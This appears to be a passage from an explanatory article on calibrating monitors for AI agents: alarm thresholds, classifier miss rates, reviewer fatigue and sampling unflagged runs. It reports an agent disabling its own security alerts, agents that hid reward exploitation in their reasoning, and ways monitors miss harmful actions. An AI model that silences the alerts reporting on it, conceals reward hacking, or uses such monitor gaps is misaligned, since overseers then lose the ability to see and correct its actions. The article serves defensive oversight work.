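The strongest responses can halt major work across an organisation. After the July incident and another finding, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek. A single alarm with a precision of 1.2% does not justify that much disruption, though a confirmed breach can.

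When the possible damage is small or reversible, the operator can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes detection useless. In the example of 100,000 runs, suppose the operator acted only when two independent monitors with the same error rates both flagged a run. Precision would rise from 1.2% to 13%, but detection would fall from 72.8% to 53%. If three monitors had to agree, precision would be 65% and detection 39%. Precision would improve less in practice because real monitors are rarely independent, and the same unusual command can cause false alarms in all of them.

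The alarm also has to reach someone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts. Agents should not have permission to change the channel a monitor uses to report on them.

### Before the action or after it

Checking an action before it runs can prevent the harm, but the agent has to wait. If each check took two seconds, a run with 300 checked actions would take ten minutes longer. Reviewing actions afterwards adds no delay and lets the reviewer use the outcome as evidence, as Snowflake's reviewers did. This approach suits actions that the operator can undo.

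Claude Code's auto mode divides actions in roughly this way. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, because users can review the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier first, unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

Any action that skips the check is a possible miss. A stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found that auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). Counting only the kinds of action that go to the classifier, it still missed 70.3%. The test used constructed scenarios, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. But miss rates can depend heavily on the test, as the gap between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% shows,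 so an operator should measure the rate on tasks like its own.

Another reason to review afterwards applies during training. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their reward while hiding this in their reasoning. If an alarm reduced the reward, a model might learn to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run, according to NDTV Profit. An operator can still pause a dangerous run without using the alarm as a training signal.

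### How much reviewers can absorb

Anthropic measured how well 1,053 paid professional testers reviewed an agent's requests and how approval fatigue affected them. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

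The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain by the setting alone, because the setting did not change.

Users may give more attention to fewer, more substantial questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that users read them more carefully. Still, a monitor that combines related questions into one would interrupt the user less often.

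The study tested developers approving their own agents' actions. Security staff who review alarms full-time may behave differently, but an operator should not assume that these reviewers can read the hundredth alarm of the day as carefully as the first.

### A procedure for choosing a threshold

An operator can set a threshold for its own agents in four steps:

1. Replay harmless runs from its own systems and record the highest score each run receives.
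2. Decide how many alarms reviewers can read carefully, and set the threshold that produces about that many.
3. Replay or stage harmful runs for each threat, and measure the detection rate at that threshold.
4. Repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes.

Suppose the company with 100,000 runs a month has time to review about 200 false alarms, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If it replays 10,000 harmless runs, it should set the threshold so that the 20 highest-scoring runs trigger an alarm. If the monitor then detects 40 of the 100 harmful runs, 40 of 240 alarms will be true, a precision of 17%. The company may prefer this to detecting 73 harmful runs among nearly 6,000 alarms, which is more than it has time to review.

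The harmless runs should come from the operator's own systems because other people's may be too easy to recognise as harmless. Axelsson describes an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that false alarms did not rise because the background traffic had stayed the same, so the test included no unfamiliar harmless activity. An operator's sample should include rare but legitimate work, such as server maintenance and security testing. Someone should also check the sample's highest-scoring runs, since real traffic may include harmful runs that nobody has noticed.

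The lower the false-alarm rate an operator wants to establish, the more harmless runs it needs to test. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 5.9% (four of 68 harmless runs). Even if none of the 68 runs had raised a false alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 4.3% at 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 0.07% at the same confidence, an operator would need about 4,300 harmless runs with no false alarms.

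An average detection rate can hide a threat that the monitor almost never catches, so each threat needs its own rate. These rates are often imprecise because the samples are small. If a monitor catches 24 of 30 staged cases of deferred execution, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 92%. If the monitor detects a threat poorly, the operator can lower the threshold for that threat alone or restrict the action directly, for example by requiring approval for every scheduled job.

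Staged attacks test only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of. To look for others, the operator can review a random sample of unflagged runs. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that OpenAI sends 5% of the activity that passes its first classifiers to the next layer because it is still assessing whether those classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the example with 100,000 runs, the monitor would miss about 27 harmful runs and leave some 94,000 unflagged. A 5% sample would contain 4,700 runs, more than most teams could read without a model's help. It would include only one or two of the missed runs on average, with a 25% chance of including none, so finding no harmful runs in the sample would be weak evidence that the monitor misses none.

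OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar checks: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. Tests on recorded incidents are useful for checking that a new version of the monitor still detects what earlier versions detected. They are weaker evidence of how it will perform on the next incident, because the developers already know what to look for in the recorded ones.

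When the model changes, tasks and users often change too, so a change in the alarm rate may have several causes. To isolate the model's effect, OpenAI gives different models the same set of past conversations to continue. For agents, another language model simulates the tool results, because a new agent may make calls that the original did not. OpenAI warns that a capable model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated results and behave differently. It also notes that blocking an action hides what the agent would have done next. An operator can therefore try a new threshold in log-only mode on low-risk work first, while the existing safeguards stay on for everything else.
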